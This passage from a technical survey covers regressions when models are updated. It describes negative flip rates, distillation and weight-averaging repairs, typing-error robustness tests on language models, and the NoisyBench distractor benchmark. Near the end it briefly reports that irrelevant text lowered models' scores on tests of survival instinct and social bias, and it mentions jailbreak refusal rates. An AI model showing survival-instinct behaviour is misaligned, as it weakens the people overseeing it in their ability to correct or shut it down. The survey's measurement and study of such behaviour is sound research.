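A gate that allowed no negative flips would therefore block almost every retrained network. One way to choose a more realistic tolerance is to retrain the baseline with a different random seed and measure the NFR between the two copies, which shows how many flips come from retraining alone.

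A more accurate model also has fewer errors that could be negative flips, so a low NFR may only reflect high accuracy. To correct for this, Yan and colleagues divide the NFR by the rate they would expect if the two models made their errors independently:

relative NFR = NFR ÷ (old model's accuracy × new model's error rate).

In the example with 10,000 items, the expected rate is 0.80 × 0.17 = 13.6%, so the relative NFR is about 37%. A value of 100% would mean that the new model is as likely to fail on items the old one got right as on any others.

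### Focal distillation

The obvious repair, giving more weight in training to the items that the old model got right, does not work well. When Yan and colleagues tried it on two successive ResNet-18 networks, the NFR fell only from 6.44% to 5.72% on ImageNet and rose from 7.77% to 11.07% on iNaturalist. They found it hard to set a weight high enough to have an effect without making the network memorise those items.

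Distillation works better. It trains the new network to reproduce the old one's outputs, including how strongly the old one favoured each wrong category. Ordinary distillation treats all training items alike, so it also discourages the new network from correcting old mistakes. Focal distillation puts more weight on the items that the old model got right. The loss for one item is

L(f_new(x), y) + [α + β · 1(old model right on x)] · D(f_new(x), f_old(x)).

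L is the ordinary classification loss. The indicator 1(…) equals 1 if the old model is right on x and 0 otherwise. In the more effective version, D is half the squared distance between the two networks' logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty for departing from the old outputs is weighted six times as heavily where the old model was right as where it was wrong. Like training with noise, this is a form of regularisation, but it penalises differences from the old model instead of sensitivity to small changes in the input.

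The table shows what different weights did when a ResNet-18 with an error rate of 30.24% gave way to another ResNet-18.

| α | β | New model's error (%) | NFR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.29 | 6.44 |
| 0 | 1 | 31.52 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 31.12 | 3.90 |
| 1 | 5 | 30.47 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 20 | 33.55 | 6.94 |

The best setting removed nearly two-thirds of the negative flips but raised the error rate by 0.18 percentage points. Setting β too high made both the negative flip rate (NFR) and the error rate worse than with no repair. Yan and colleagues got a lower NFR, 1.70%, by using the averaged outputs of 16 networks for both the old model and the new one. Averaging also lowers the error rate, but Yan and colleagues consider it impractical for large services because every prediction requires running 16 networks.

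A developer could also build the gate's tolerance into training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a 2021 formulation by Xie and colleagues that requires the NFR to stay at zero or below a set constant. To make the problem solvable, they replaced this requirement with a looser distillation term. Training then encourages the limit but does not guarantee it, so the gate still has to measure the NFR.

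### Averaging the old and new weights

With focal distillation, a developer who wants a different balance between accuracy and flips has to train the model again. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, avoid this by mixing the two models after training. Their method, Backward Compatible Weight Interpolation (BCWI), computes

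θ = α · θ_old + (1 − α) · θ_new,

where θ_old and θ_new list all the weights (parameters) of the two networks. Here α is simply the old model's share. The developer can try many values on held-out data without retraining, and the result is one network that costs no more to run than either of the originals.

The average is useful only if the two networks have similar weights. Schumann and colleagues therefore start the new model from the old model's weights and train it on the old and new data together. The more common procedure, fine-tuning the pretrained network again, produced a model three times as far from the old one. Mixtures of that model and the old one had high training loss and low accuracy.

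The experiments used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on three classification tasks. MASSIVE has 60 kinds of request to a voice assistant, Banking77 has 77 kinds of banking query, and AG News has four news topics. Some updates added training examples for existing classes, such as adding 500 examples to the original 1,000 for MASSIVE. Others added new classes, such as adding 13 classes to an original 47. The researchers ran each experiment with ten random seeds and tested the updated models on 4,000 items. The table compares BCWI with the common procedure, listing accuracy and then NFR, both in per cent.

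| Update | Old accuracy | Common procedure | BCWI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE, more data | 81.8 | 83.4 / 3.3 | 83.4 / 1.4 |
| Banking77, more data | 82.8 | 86.2 / 3.0 | 85.5 / 0.8 |
| AG News, more data | 85.0 | 88.0 / 3.4 | 88.0 / 1.5 |
| MASSIVE, new classes | 68.8 | 83.9 / 3.2 | 83.2 / 1.4 |
| Banking77, new classes | 80.0 | 86.5 / 2.8 | 86.0 / 1.0 |
| AG News, new class | 70.4 | 87.9 / 3.5 | 87.6 / 3.6 |

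In five of the six updates, the NFR fell by more than half. Part of this drop comes from starting at the old weights, which lowered the NFR from 3.0% to 1.6% before any averaging when the Banking77 update added more data. Schumann and colleagues say the method preserves the new model's accuracy. Any loss was mostly within the margin of error, but when the MASSIVE update added new classes, accuracy fell by 0.7 points, which exceeded the margin.

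BCWI did not help when AG News gained a fourth topic. The old model had not been trained on that topic, and mixing in more of its weights quickly drives accuracy on new classes towards zero. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses the same situation in image classifiers with a method that preserves the margins between logits for the old classes while the network learns the new ones.

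On MASSIVE with more data, distillation did about as well as BCWI (an NFR of 1.5% against 1.4%), so the advantage of averaging there is mainly convenience. The researchers lowered the NFR to 0.7% by averaging 16 new models before mixing in the old one. Training then takes 16 times as long, but the final model takes no more compute to run.

### Accuracy on shifted data, and the WiSE-FT experiment

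A model can have negative flips on clean inputs without losing robustness to noise. The two ResNet-152 copies each get many clean pictures wrong that the other gets right, but neither is necessarily worse than the other on noisy ones. A developer has to measure the score on perturbed inputs separately, and it can help to compute flip rates on those inputs too. If negative flips outnumber positive ones on the perturbed inputs, the candidate has a robustness regression, and the developer can use the list of flips to find the items responsible.

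Averaging weights can repair losses of accuracy on unfamiliar inputs as well as flips. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, showed this with CLIP, a network that learned from pictures and captions on the web. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the caption that fits it best, such as "a photo of a lemon", and needs no training on the particular categories. The researchers fine-tuned all of its picture-reading weights on ImageNet, then averaged the result with the original. They call the method WiSE-FT and write it as

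θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁,

where θ₀ is the original model and θ₁ the fine-tuned one, so here α is the new model's share. They tested the three models on ImageNet and on five natural shifts, with α = 0.5.

| Test set | Original CLIP (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Averaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 (a fresh version of the test set) | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and the like) | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
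| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet (everyday objects) | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled a ResNet-50) | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.6 points and lowered it on the shifted sets by 4.8 points on average, a pattern much like that of candidate B in the first section. Among the shifted sets, accuracy rose only on ImageNet-V2, the one most like the training data. The averaged model recovered the whole loss and was more accurate on every test set than either of the models it combined. The result did not depend on a lucky choice of α, since the best value for the shifted sets would have raised average accuracy on them only from 76.9% to 77.4%.

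The reason is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the last layer. If g(x) is the output of the earlier layers and W₀ and W₁ are the two versions of the last one, then

g(x) · [(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α) · g(x)W₀ + α · g(x)W₁.

Averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' outputs. Where the models disagree, the averaged model usually predicts the category that had the larger lead in its own model's outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model had larger leads on shifted pictures and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so the prediction of the more accurate model tended to prevail in each case. This equivalence does not hold when fine-tuning changes every layer. Averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random numbers gives accuracy no better than guessing. Weight averaging seems to work here because the fine-tuned model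 was trained starting from the original.

The experiments also show why a gate should test on shifted data. Two training runs with different learning rates (the size of each training step) differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted data. On six further shifts, including satellite pictures from other regions and years, averaging scored 1.7 to 23.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model, and it lowered the score on the ordinary test data by at most 0.3 points.

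These tests did not include synthetic noise or blur, so a developer whose candidate fails on noisy images cannot assume that averaging will fix it. Averaging is still easy to try if the old weights are available.

### From classifiers to models that generate text

Researchers had measured negative flips in language models since 2021, but mainly on classification tasks like those in the BCWI experiments. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) extended the measure to text generation. It covers systems in which a developer adds a small set of task-specific weights, called an adapter, to a general base model and has to retrain the adapter when a new base model comes out. The models tested are long out of date, but the flips were large. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday understanding, barely changed, from 72.7% to 72.9%, but the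 NFR was 10.3%.

MUSCLE continues training the new adapter with a different loss. When the adapter predicts a token (a word or part of one) correctly, the loss pulls its output towards that of the new model. Otherwise, the loss pulls it towards that of the old model. On HellaSwag, this lowered the NFR from 10.3% to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. The higher accuracy explains part of the fall in flips. The relative NFR fell from about 52% to 41%, a proportional drop roughly half as large.

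Many tasks for language models have no answer key. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, studied preference alignment, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer. They count a negative flip when a judge rates the aligned model's response below that of the model before alignment. FlipGuard adds a penalty to the alignment loss:

L_align − γ · 1(new model is worse on x) · log π(y|x).

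Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the better response y, and γ is small, usually 0.01. The test for whether the new model is worse depends on the training method. With PPO, which learns from scores, the test compares the two models' responses using a separate scoring model. With DPO, which learns from pairs of good and bad responses, the test is whether the new model gives the good response a lower probability than the old one did.

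On UltraFeedback, a set of varied instructions, FlipGuard lowered the NFR of a DPO-trained model from 24.1% to 20.6% when Llama 3 was the judge. For the same DPO model without FlipGuard, the NFR was 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 55.9% with the scoring model. Because the rate depends so heavily on the judge, a developer who sets a tolerance for it has to keep the judge fixed. DPO also cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 39.9% to 5.5%. With FlipGuard, accuracy was 24.7%, a recovery of a little over half of the loss.

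More recent work confirms that averages hide such losses in language models. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) examined the further training that turned Qwen2.5 into a programming model. The fall in average accuracy suggested little forgetting, but an item-by-item count showed a moderate amount. Sheng and Lu studied updates between open models of seven to nine billion parameters. They tested five updates on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The old models had solved 43 to 125 of these, and each new model failed 10 to 17 that its predecessor had solved. Each model always chose its most probable next token, because random sampling can change an answer even without an update.

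Averaging weights has been less dependable for these models than for CLIP. *CapTrack* (2026) tests several ways to merge Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on legal material, and concludes that general-purpose merging is unlikely to prevent forgetting without also limiting what the model learns. In the 2025 study of forgetting, a merge of Qwen2.5 Instruct with the reasoning model OpenThinker3 often repeated words or phrases and typically gave no final answer. A merged model therefore needs to go through the full gate, like any other repaired candidate.

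### Whether keeping old answers also keeps old errors

A model that stays close to its predecessor may also keep its predecessor's mistakes. Focal distillation reduces this risk but does not remove it, because α = 1 still pulls the new model towards the old outputs where the old model was wrong. Setting α to zero does not solve the problem, since distilling only on the items that the old model got right left the NFR at 5.25% in the ResNet-18 experiment and raised the error rate by more than a point. Yan and colleagues explain that to avoid flips, the new network has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the items.

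The error rates and negative flip rates (NFRs) show how many corrections the new model loses when it is trained with focal distillation. The positive flip rate equals the gain in accuracy plus the NFR, so the difference between its values with and without focal distillation is the loss in percentage points.

| Update | Negative flips avoided | Positive flips given up |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to another ResNet-18 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
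| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, with more training data | 1.1 | 4.9 |

When the two models are equally good, the repair loses about one correction for each new failure it prevents, and a developer who considers new failures worse than old ones should accept that trade. In the last update, the repair loses more than four corrections for each new failure it prevents, so it is worthwhile only if a new failure does more than four times as much harm as a correction does good. The objection is therefore strong when the old model is much weaker than the new one.

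MUSCLE reports a similar result. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the GSM8K problems, while its successor, Phi 1.5, solved 30.0%. Training Phi 1.5 for compatibility with Phi 1 lowered its score to 27.0% and reduced the negative flip rate (NFR) only from 2.01% to 1.97%. Echterhoff and colleagues doubt that developers should want compatibility with such a weak model. They also warn that the method could pass on the old model's biases, but they did not test for this.

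They also dispute that repeating an old mistake is always bad. Users may have learned to work around a familiar error, and a different wrong answer can disrupt their workarounds. Träuble and colleagues, by contrast, treat a change from one wrong answer to another as harmless. Which view is better depends on how the model is used. Consistency helps someone who always corrects the same wrong tag on a photograph, but it doesn't help a patient who has been misdiagnosed.

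Another option is to leave the new model unchanged and decide case by case which answer to use. Träuble and colleagues do this for stored predictions, such as the tags in a photo collection. They estimate the probability that each label is correct from successive models' answers and how often each model confuses one category with another. They replace a stored label only if the new one is more probable by a factor larger than the ratio of a negative flip's harm to a positive flip's benefit. If that ratio is 10, a new label with probability 0.6 replaces an old one with probability 0.05 but not one with probability 0.1.

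For live requests, Sheng and Lu propose sending the inputs most at risk of flipping from right to wrong back to the old model. The old model's errors then return only on those inputs, but the developer has to keep both models running and predict where flips will occur. On multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, the new model's confidence was the best predictor. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two models gave to an answer added useful information more often. No signal was best for every update, and the fallback is only a proof of concept.

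*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* uses a single answering model and withholds doubtful answers instead of replacing them. This can also withhold correct answers, so the paper sets the threshold by measuring how often this happens on held-out pictures.

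## Typing errors in prompts to GPT-5.4 and smaller language models

A few typing errors in a question can turn a language model's right answer into a wrong one, as can updating the model. People often make such errors and readers can usually still understand the text, so they are an obvious perturbation for a gate to test. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a test that a gate could adopt with some corrections.

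The researchers perturbed prompts in three ways. Keyboard noise replaces a letter with one beside it on the keyboard, so "reason" becomes "reaspn". A character swap exchanges two neighbouring letters, so "problem" becomes "porblem". Filler adds phrases such as "um" or "you know" without changing the original words. They applied each perturbation at rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the words. For keyboard noise and swaps, they altered one randomly chosen place in each selected word.

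The questions came from four benchmarks. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and PIQA asks which of two ways of doing a physical task would work. HellaSwag and GSM8K, described in the previous section, test everyday understanding and school mathematics. For the open models, the researchers drew 1,000 items from each benchmark and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The models always chose the most probable next token. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters.

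| Benchmark | Clean | Filler, 10% | Keyboard, 10% | Swaps, 10% | Keyboard, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 87.8 | 87.0 | 80.3 | 81.2 | 54.9 |
| PIQA | 89.2 | 88.4 | 72.5 | 72.1 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 86.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 70.8 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K | 84.5 | 84.0 | 70.6 | 56.9 | 19.1 |

Filler changed accuracy by at most one point. On GSM8K, misspelling a tenth of the words lowered accuracy by 14 points with keyboard noise and 28 with swaps. Both drops are far larger than sampling error on 1,000 items could explain. At 30% keyboard noise, the model did no better than chance on PIQA. A gate that used this much noise could miss a robustness regression on PIQA, because the candidate and the baseline might both score at chance.

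### GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and on

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, can reason in hidden text before it answers, and a setting controls how much it reasons. Zhu and colleagues tested it on 100 items per benchmark, with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. These are its scores, in per cent, on clean prompts and on prompts with keyboard noise in 10% of the words.

| Benchmark | Off: clean | Off: keyboard | Fall | On: clean | On: keyboard | Fall |
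|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88 | 77 | 11 | 89 | 70 | 19 |
| PIQA | 95 | 79 | 16 | 91 | 83 | 8 |
| HellaSwag | 83 | 77 | 6 | 86 | 63 | 23 |
| GSM8K | 97 | 93 | 4 | 96 | 87 | 9 |
| Average | 90.8 | 81.5 | 9.3 | 90.5 | 75.8 | 14.7 |

Swaps lowered the average by 5.0 points with reasoning off and by 8.7 points with it on. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning worsens the weakness, apparently because an early misreading carries through more steps.

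The comparison is between two settings of one trained model, so it is not evidence that training made GPT-5.4 less robust. It also doesn't show a tradeoff between robustness and capability, because the clean scores show no capability gain. But if reasoning off were the baseline and reasoning on the candidate, a gate that checked only clean scores could miss the drop of almost six points in the keyboard score, because the clean scores are nearly identical.

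With only 100 items per benchmark, chance could explain some of the difference between the two falls, which is 5.5 points before rounding. A score p on 100 items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/100). For an average over four benchmarks, the squared standard error is the sum of the four squared errors divided by 16. This gives 1.4 and 1.9 points for the clean and keyboard averages with reasoning off, and 1.5 and 2.1 with it on. If the four averages were independent, the difference between the falls would have a standard error of

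√(1.4² + 1.9² + 1.5² + 2.1²) ≈ 3.5 points,

and a 95% interval from about −1 to 12 points, which includes zero.

That assumption is probably too pessimistic. If both settings used the same questions, an item that was hard in one condition was probably hard in the others, and this correlation reduces the standard error. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of results on an item, the standard error would be about 2.5 points and the interval would run from about 1 to 10. Choosing between these estimates requires the item-by-item results. Both assume that the 100 items are a random sample, and neither accounts for chance in which typing errors were drawn or for variation in the model's answers from run to run.

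About three-quarters of the difference between having reasoning on and off comes from HellaSwag. On the other three benchmarks, scores fell by an average of 10.3 points with reasoning off and 12.0 with it on. The result is suggestive, and a developer should repeat the test on more items before acting on it.

Reasoning looks better in an experiment with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When the prompt asked for step-by-step working, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 42% to 90% on clean prompts and from 40% to 70% on prompts with swaps. The robustness gap grew from 2 points to 20, but a user who types badly would still be much better off with reasoning, as with candidate C in the first section. Zhu and colleagues count this result against reasoning because the gap did not close.

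*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares nine open models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Tuning raised scores on clean prompts, but typing errors often lowered the tuned models' scores by at least as many points as the original models' scores. The tuned models still generally scored higher than the originals on misspelt prompts, so this too was mostly a wider gap between clean and misspelt scores, not a robustness regression.

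### Whether larger models cope better

Llama-3.3-70B lost 13 points on GSM8K under swaps and 1 point under keyboard noise, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 28 and 18 points, respectively. On a second set of 100 items, the 70B model lost 16 and 5 points. The 70B model's smaller losses are evidence that scale can help, although the two models also come from different releases and each 70B test used only 100 items.

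Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in two of three model families. When 10% of the words had typing errors, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its clean score and the largest lost 3.7%. In the Qwen family, the smallest and largest models each lost 5.7%.

The 70B model did much worse on Chinese mathematics problems, where keyboard noise cut its accuracy from 94% to 64%. This noise replaced a character with its neighbour in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. Most people type Chinese by spelling out the sounds, so they would not normally make this error.

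### Broken tokens and diverted attention

Before a language model processes a prompt, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, but the tokeniser often splits a misspelling of it into several, some of them rare in the training text. Zhu and colleagues call this "fragmentation".

One hypothesis is that the word fragments created by typing errors draw attention away from the rest of the prompt. Attention determines how much the processing of one token draws on each of the others. Its weights add up to 1, so more weight on the fragments leaves less for other words. In one GSM8K item, keyboard noise lengthened the prompt from 48 tokens to 63, and 67% of the attention in four middle layers went to fragments. Llama-3.1-8B answered 4 instead of 14.

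The researchers tested whether the two effects cause the errors by running models on misspelt GSM8K prompts while substituting the attention pattern from the clean prompt, the clean tokens' internal representations, or both. Substituting only the attention pattern significantly reduced accuracy in three of the four models, because it directed them to the wrong content. Substituting only the representations significantly improved accuracy in just one. Substituting both recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. Suppressing attention to the odd tokens also reduced accuracy, which suggests that a model needs these fragments to work out what the user meant.

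Another experiment tested whether misspelt prompts hurt performance only because they contain more tokens. Llama-3.1-8B answered 500 GSM8K items in five versions, one of them padded with neutral words to the length of the misspelt prompts. Fragmentation here is the number of new tokens divided by the number in the clean prompt.

| Prompt | Tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
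| Clean | 59 | 0.000 | 69.4 |
| Filler | 63 | 0.010 | 68.6 |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 0.010 | 66.2 |
| Keyboard noise | 62 | 0.080 | 64.2 |
| Swaps | 62 | 0.079 | 68.2 |

Swaps caused as much fragmentation as keyboard noise but lowered the score by only 1.2 points, less than padding did, which does not fit the fragmentation explanation. The difference between keyboard noise and padding is only ten items, well within a standard error of about three points for independent samples. The control also did not reproduce the losses it was supposed to explain. In the main experiment, the same model lost 18 points to keyboard noise and 28 to swaps at the same 10% rate.

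Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the misfit and rely instead on a regression over 4,160 cases that the models had answered correctly on clean prompts. An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 1.93. However, the regression pools cases with noise rates from 5% to 30%, so the effect of fragmentation may partly reflect the number of misspelt words.

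Two other results suggest that broken tokens are only part of the cause. Errors typical of scanned text, such as confusing characters that look alike, fragmented GSM8K prompts more than swaps did but lowered the 70B model's score by only 4 points, compared with 16 for swaps. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because such fragments appeared in the models' training data. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept the spelling correct but split the text into unusual tokens. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its performance and Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7%. On GSM8K, random splits throughout the prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 11.7 points, less than half its drop in Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, where swaps misspelt a tenth of the words. The two experiments used different prompts, but the wrong letters seem to do more harm than splitting alone.

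### Typing errors that change the right answer

On GSM8K, the best predictor of a new error was whether a swap had affected a number. When it had, 77% of previously right answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it had not. But swapping digits, such as changing 12 to 21, may change the right answer, in which case a model that solves the altered problem correctly is marked wrong. This inflates the measured loss of accuracy and makes such swaps unsuitable for a gate, which needs perturbations that preserve the right answer.

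Typing errors in numbers don't account for the whole loss. A third of the right answers were lost even when the numbers were intact, and Qwen3.5-9B lost 15 to 17 points on PIQA and HellaSwag, which depend much less on numbers. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem of altered numbers by leaving them all unchanged, whether written in digits or in words.

Their typing errors are also more realistic. Longer words attract more errors, the errors tend to fall in the middle or at the end of a word, and swaps occur only between letters that a touch typist would type with different hands. On average, people judged 10 of 15 English sentences with these errors natural, against about 5 of 15 for a version that ignored the keyboard. On mathematics problems with errors in 10% of the words, a four-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 53.8% with the realistic errors and 46.9% with those that ignored the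 keyboard. With errors in 70% of the words, it scored 38.8% and 12.0%. Zhu and colleagues' noise takes the keyboard into account when it replaces letters, but not when it swaps them.

### Spell-checking and self-repair

Zhu and colleagues tested spell-checking prompts before Llama-3.1-8B answered them, using 100 items each from BoolQ and GSM8K. Under keyboard noise, spell-checking recovered 30% of the lost accuracy on BoolQ (three items) and 13% on GSM8K (two items). Under swaps, where it often chose a real but wrong word, it lowered accuracy by a further one item on BoolQ and four on GSM8K. The net gain across both types of error was zero.

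Self-repair, in which the model first rewrites the prompt, recovered half of the accuracy lost to keyboard noise on GSM8K but none of the accuracy lost to swaps. On BoolQ, it reduced accuracy under keyboard noise from 73% to 13% because the rewriting changed passages that the questions depended on. Guessing gives about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so many of the rewritten prompts probably no longer led to a usable answer. Using a 70B model to rewrite the prompts was safer, but it helped only with keyboard noise on BoolQ.

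The researchers also built a detector that looks for rare, surprising or fragmented words. It found most of the misspelt words, but the corrector restored the original word only 67% to 70% of the time, and accuracy did not rise significantly for any of the four models on either benchmark. When the noise turns one number into another, the prompt contains no trace of the original number. If a candidate model fails the test, its developer therefore can't rely on a spell-checker and may have to train the model on noisy prompts.

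### Noise in requests for code

In *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the same weakness in code-writing models. They altered programming problems with keyboard errors, synonyms or complete rephrasing, and counted how often a model's first program passed the tests. Four commercial models had these pass rates on HumanEval, in per cent:

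| Model | Clean | Keyboard errors | Synonyms | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 87.8 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 97.6 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.2 | 95.1 | 97.6 | 94.5 |

Keyboard errors lowered GPT-5's score by 9.8 points and GPT-4o's by 6.1, but GPT-5 still scored higher on the prompts with errors. A developer who replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 would therefore see no robustness regression on this test. However, GPT-5 solved only four more of the 164 problems when the prompts had keyboard errors, so the order could easily change if the test were repeated.

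Keyboard errors lowered the HumanEval scores of six open models by 10 to 19 points. On MBPP, a set of 500 short problems, five of the six lost four points or less, perhaps partly because the errors changed under 10% of the words in MBPP and about 35% in HumanEval. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, fell from 76.2% to 61.0% on MBPP, so larger models are not always more robust.

Some of the noise damaged the tasks themselves. In one example, keyboard errors garbled the name of the function the model had to write, and a program that copies the garbled name may fail even if its logic is correct. In another, the synonym tool replaced the variable y with "atomic number 39", which refers to yttrium, the element with the symbol Y. As with the altered numbers in GSM8K, such changes make it hard to tell whether a failure comes from a weak model or a damaged question.

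Yang and colleagues also found that correcting typing errors in the prompt first was unreliable. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B corrected keyboard errors using a few examples, its score on MBPP fell from 80.0% to 19.2%.

### What a gate would have to include

A gate can test for this weakness with misspelt prompts, in the same way as it tests other perturbations. The result may affect which model a developer should choose. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), typing errors in legal questions lowered the accuracy of three models by different amounts, possibly enough to change how they ranked.

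The errors should go into the user's question, not the benchmark's instructions, as in Zhao and colleagues' test. They should leave numbers, function names and code unchanged, and someone should check a sample by hand to confirm that the original answers are still correct. It is better to test several noise levels than one. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) applies typing errors, doubled letters and missing letters each to 10%, 30% and 50% of the words, which gives nine perturbed versions of each benchmark. The lower levels matter most for a gate because they are closer to ordinary typing and leave room for models' scores to differ.

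As with image corruptions, each type of error needs its own tolerance, and so does each task and language. With errors in 10% of the words, the Gemma models lost 11.9% of their score in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali but nothing in English, so a gate that tested only English would have missed these losses. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that robustness varies across languages even when the only change is how the text is split into tokens.

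The developer should also test the model in every setting available to users, including with reasoning on and off. If a spell-checker or rewriting step will run in service, the test should include it, on both clean and misspelt prompts, because it can damage a question that had no errors. The test also needs enough items to detect the smallest loss that matters. The GPT-5.4 comparison used 400 items, and halving its standard error would take about 1,600.

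## Training language models to withstand irrelevant text and noisy instructions

A language model can also get a correctly spelt question wrong because of the text around it. Models that search the web or use other programs receive documents, tool outputs and old conversation along with each question, and much of this may be unrelated to the task. Irrelevant or misleading text of this kind is called a distractor. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, measured how much distractors hurt performance and tried several ways to train models to resist them.

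### NoisyBench

Their benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions from 11 existing test sets. Three sets require finding answers in retrieved documents, and three test reasoning in logic, mathematics and science. Another three test alignment: two look for signs of self-awareness and a survival instinct, and the third, BBQ, looks for social bias. The last two simulate customer service for a shop and an airline, where the model has to use tools. Each question comes in four versions:

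- no distractor
- random documents
- random chat history, taken from other people's conversations with chatbots
- a hard negative, which resembles the question's topic but does not help to answer it

The retrieval sets already had hard negatives, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the other distractors. Automated checks removed any that gave away or changed the answer. The distractors come before the question, and most are longer than 12,000 tokens. The table gives each model's average score out of 100.

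| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

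These averages are harmonic means (11 divided by the sum of 1/score), so one very low score pulls them down sharply. The largest loss, 80.6% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B with hard negatives, depends heavily on the shop task, where the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The model's arithmetic mean fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the loss with hard negatives is 38% by the harmonic mean and 29% by the arithmetic mean. The losses are large either way, but a gate that used the harmonic mean could block a candidate over a one-point change on its worst task.

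Replacing gpt-oss-120b with Gemini 2.5 Pro would raise the clean average by 5.8 points but lower the hard-negative average by 2.2, the same pattern as candidate B in the first section. Two retrieval sets account for this robustness regression. On the other nine, Gemini's ordinary average with hard negatives is higher, at 61.8 against 57.9. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more robust.

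Lee and colleagues also conclude that random text can make a model misaligned. Random chat lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the survival-instinct test from 84.4 to 53.7. But the drops they cite on BBQ, such as Gemini's from 94.0 to 60.5, occurred with hard negatives. Random documents lowered Gemini's BBQ score only to 90.0. A lower score may also reflect confusion more than bad conduct. On two jailbreak benchmarks, random documents improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's average refusal rate from 38.1% to 49.0%.

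More reasoning did not improve accuracy. As distractors became more similar to the question, the models used more tokens and answered fewer questions correctly. Tools such as a document search raised scores when there were no distractors, but lowered them when there were, because early mistakes carried over into later steps. A gate therefore has to test models with tools as well.

### Four repairs compared

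Lee and colleagues tried to repair three of the open models. The repair that needed the fewest resources was a prompt format designed to help a model find relevant information in a long text. They also tested three systems that rewrite the prompt or keep notes from earlier attempts, but these made no noticeable difference and sometimes discarded information needed for the task.

The other repairs involved training on NoisyInstruct, a dataset built for the purpose. Some of its examples contain only a question and an answer. Others add a distractor, a hint with useful background, or both. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a given answer and the relevant reference. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. The reinforcement learning method used here, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and compares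 their rewards.

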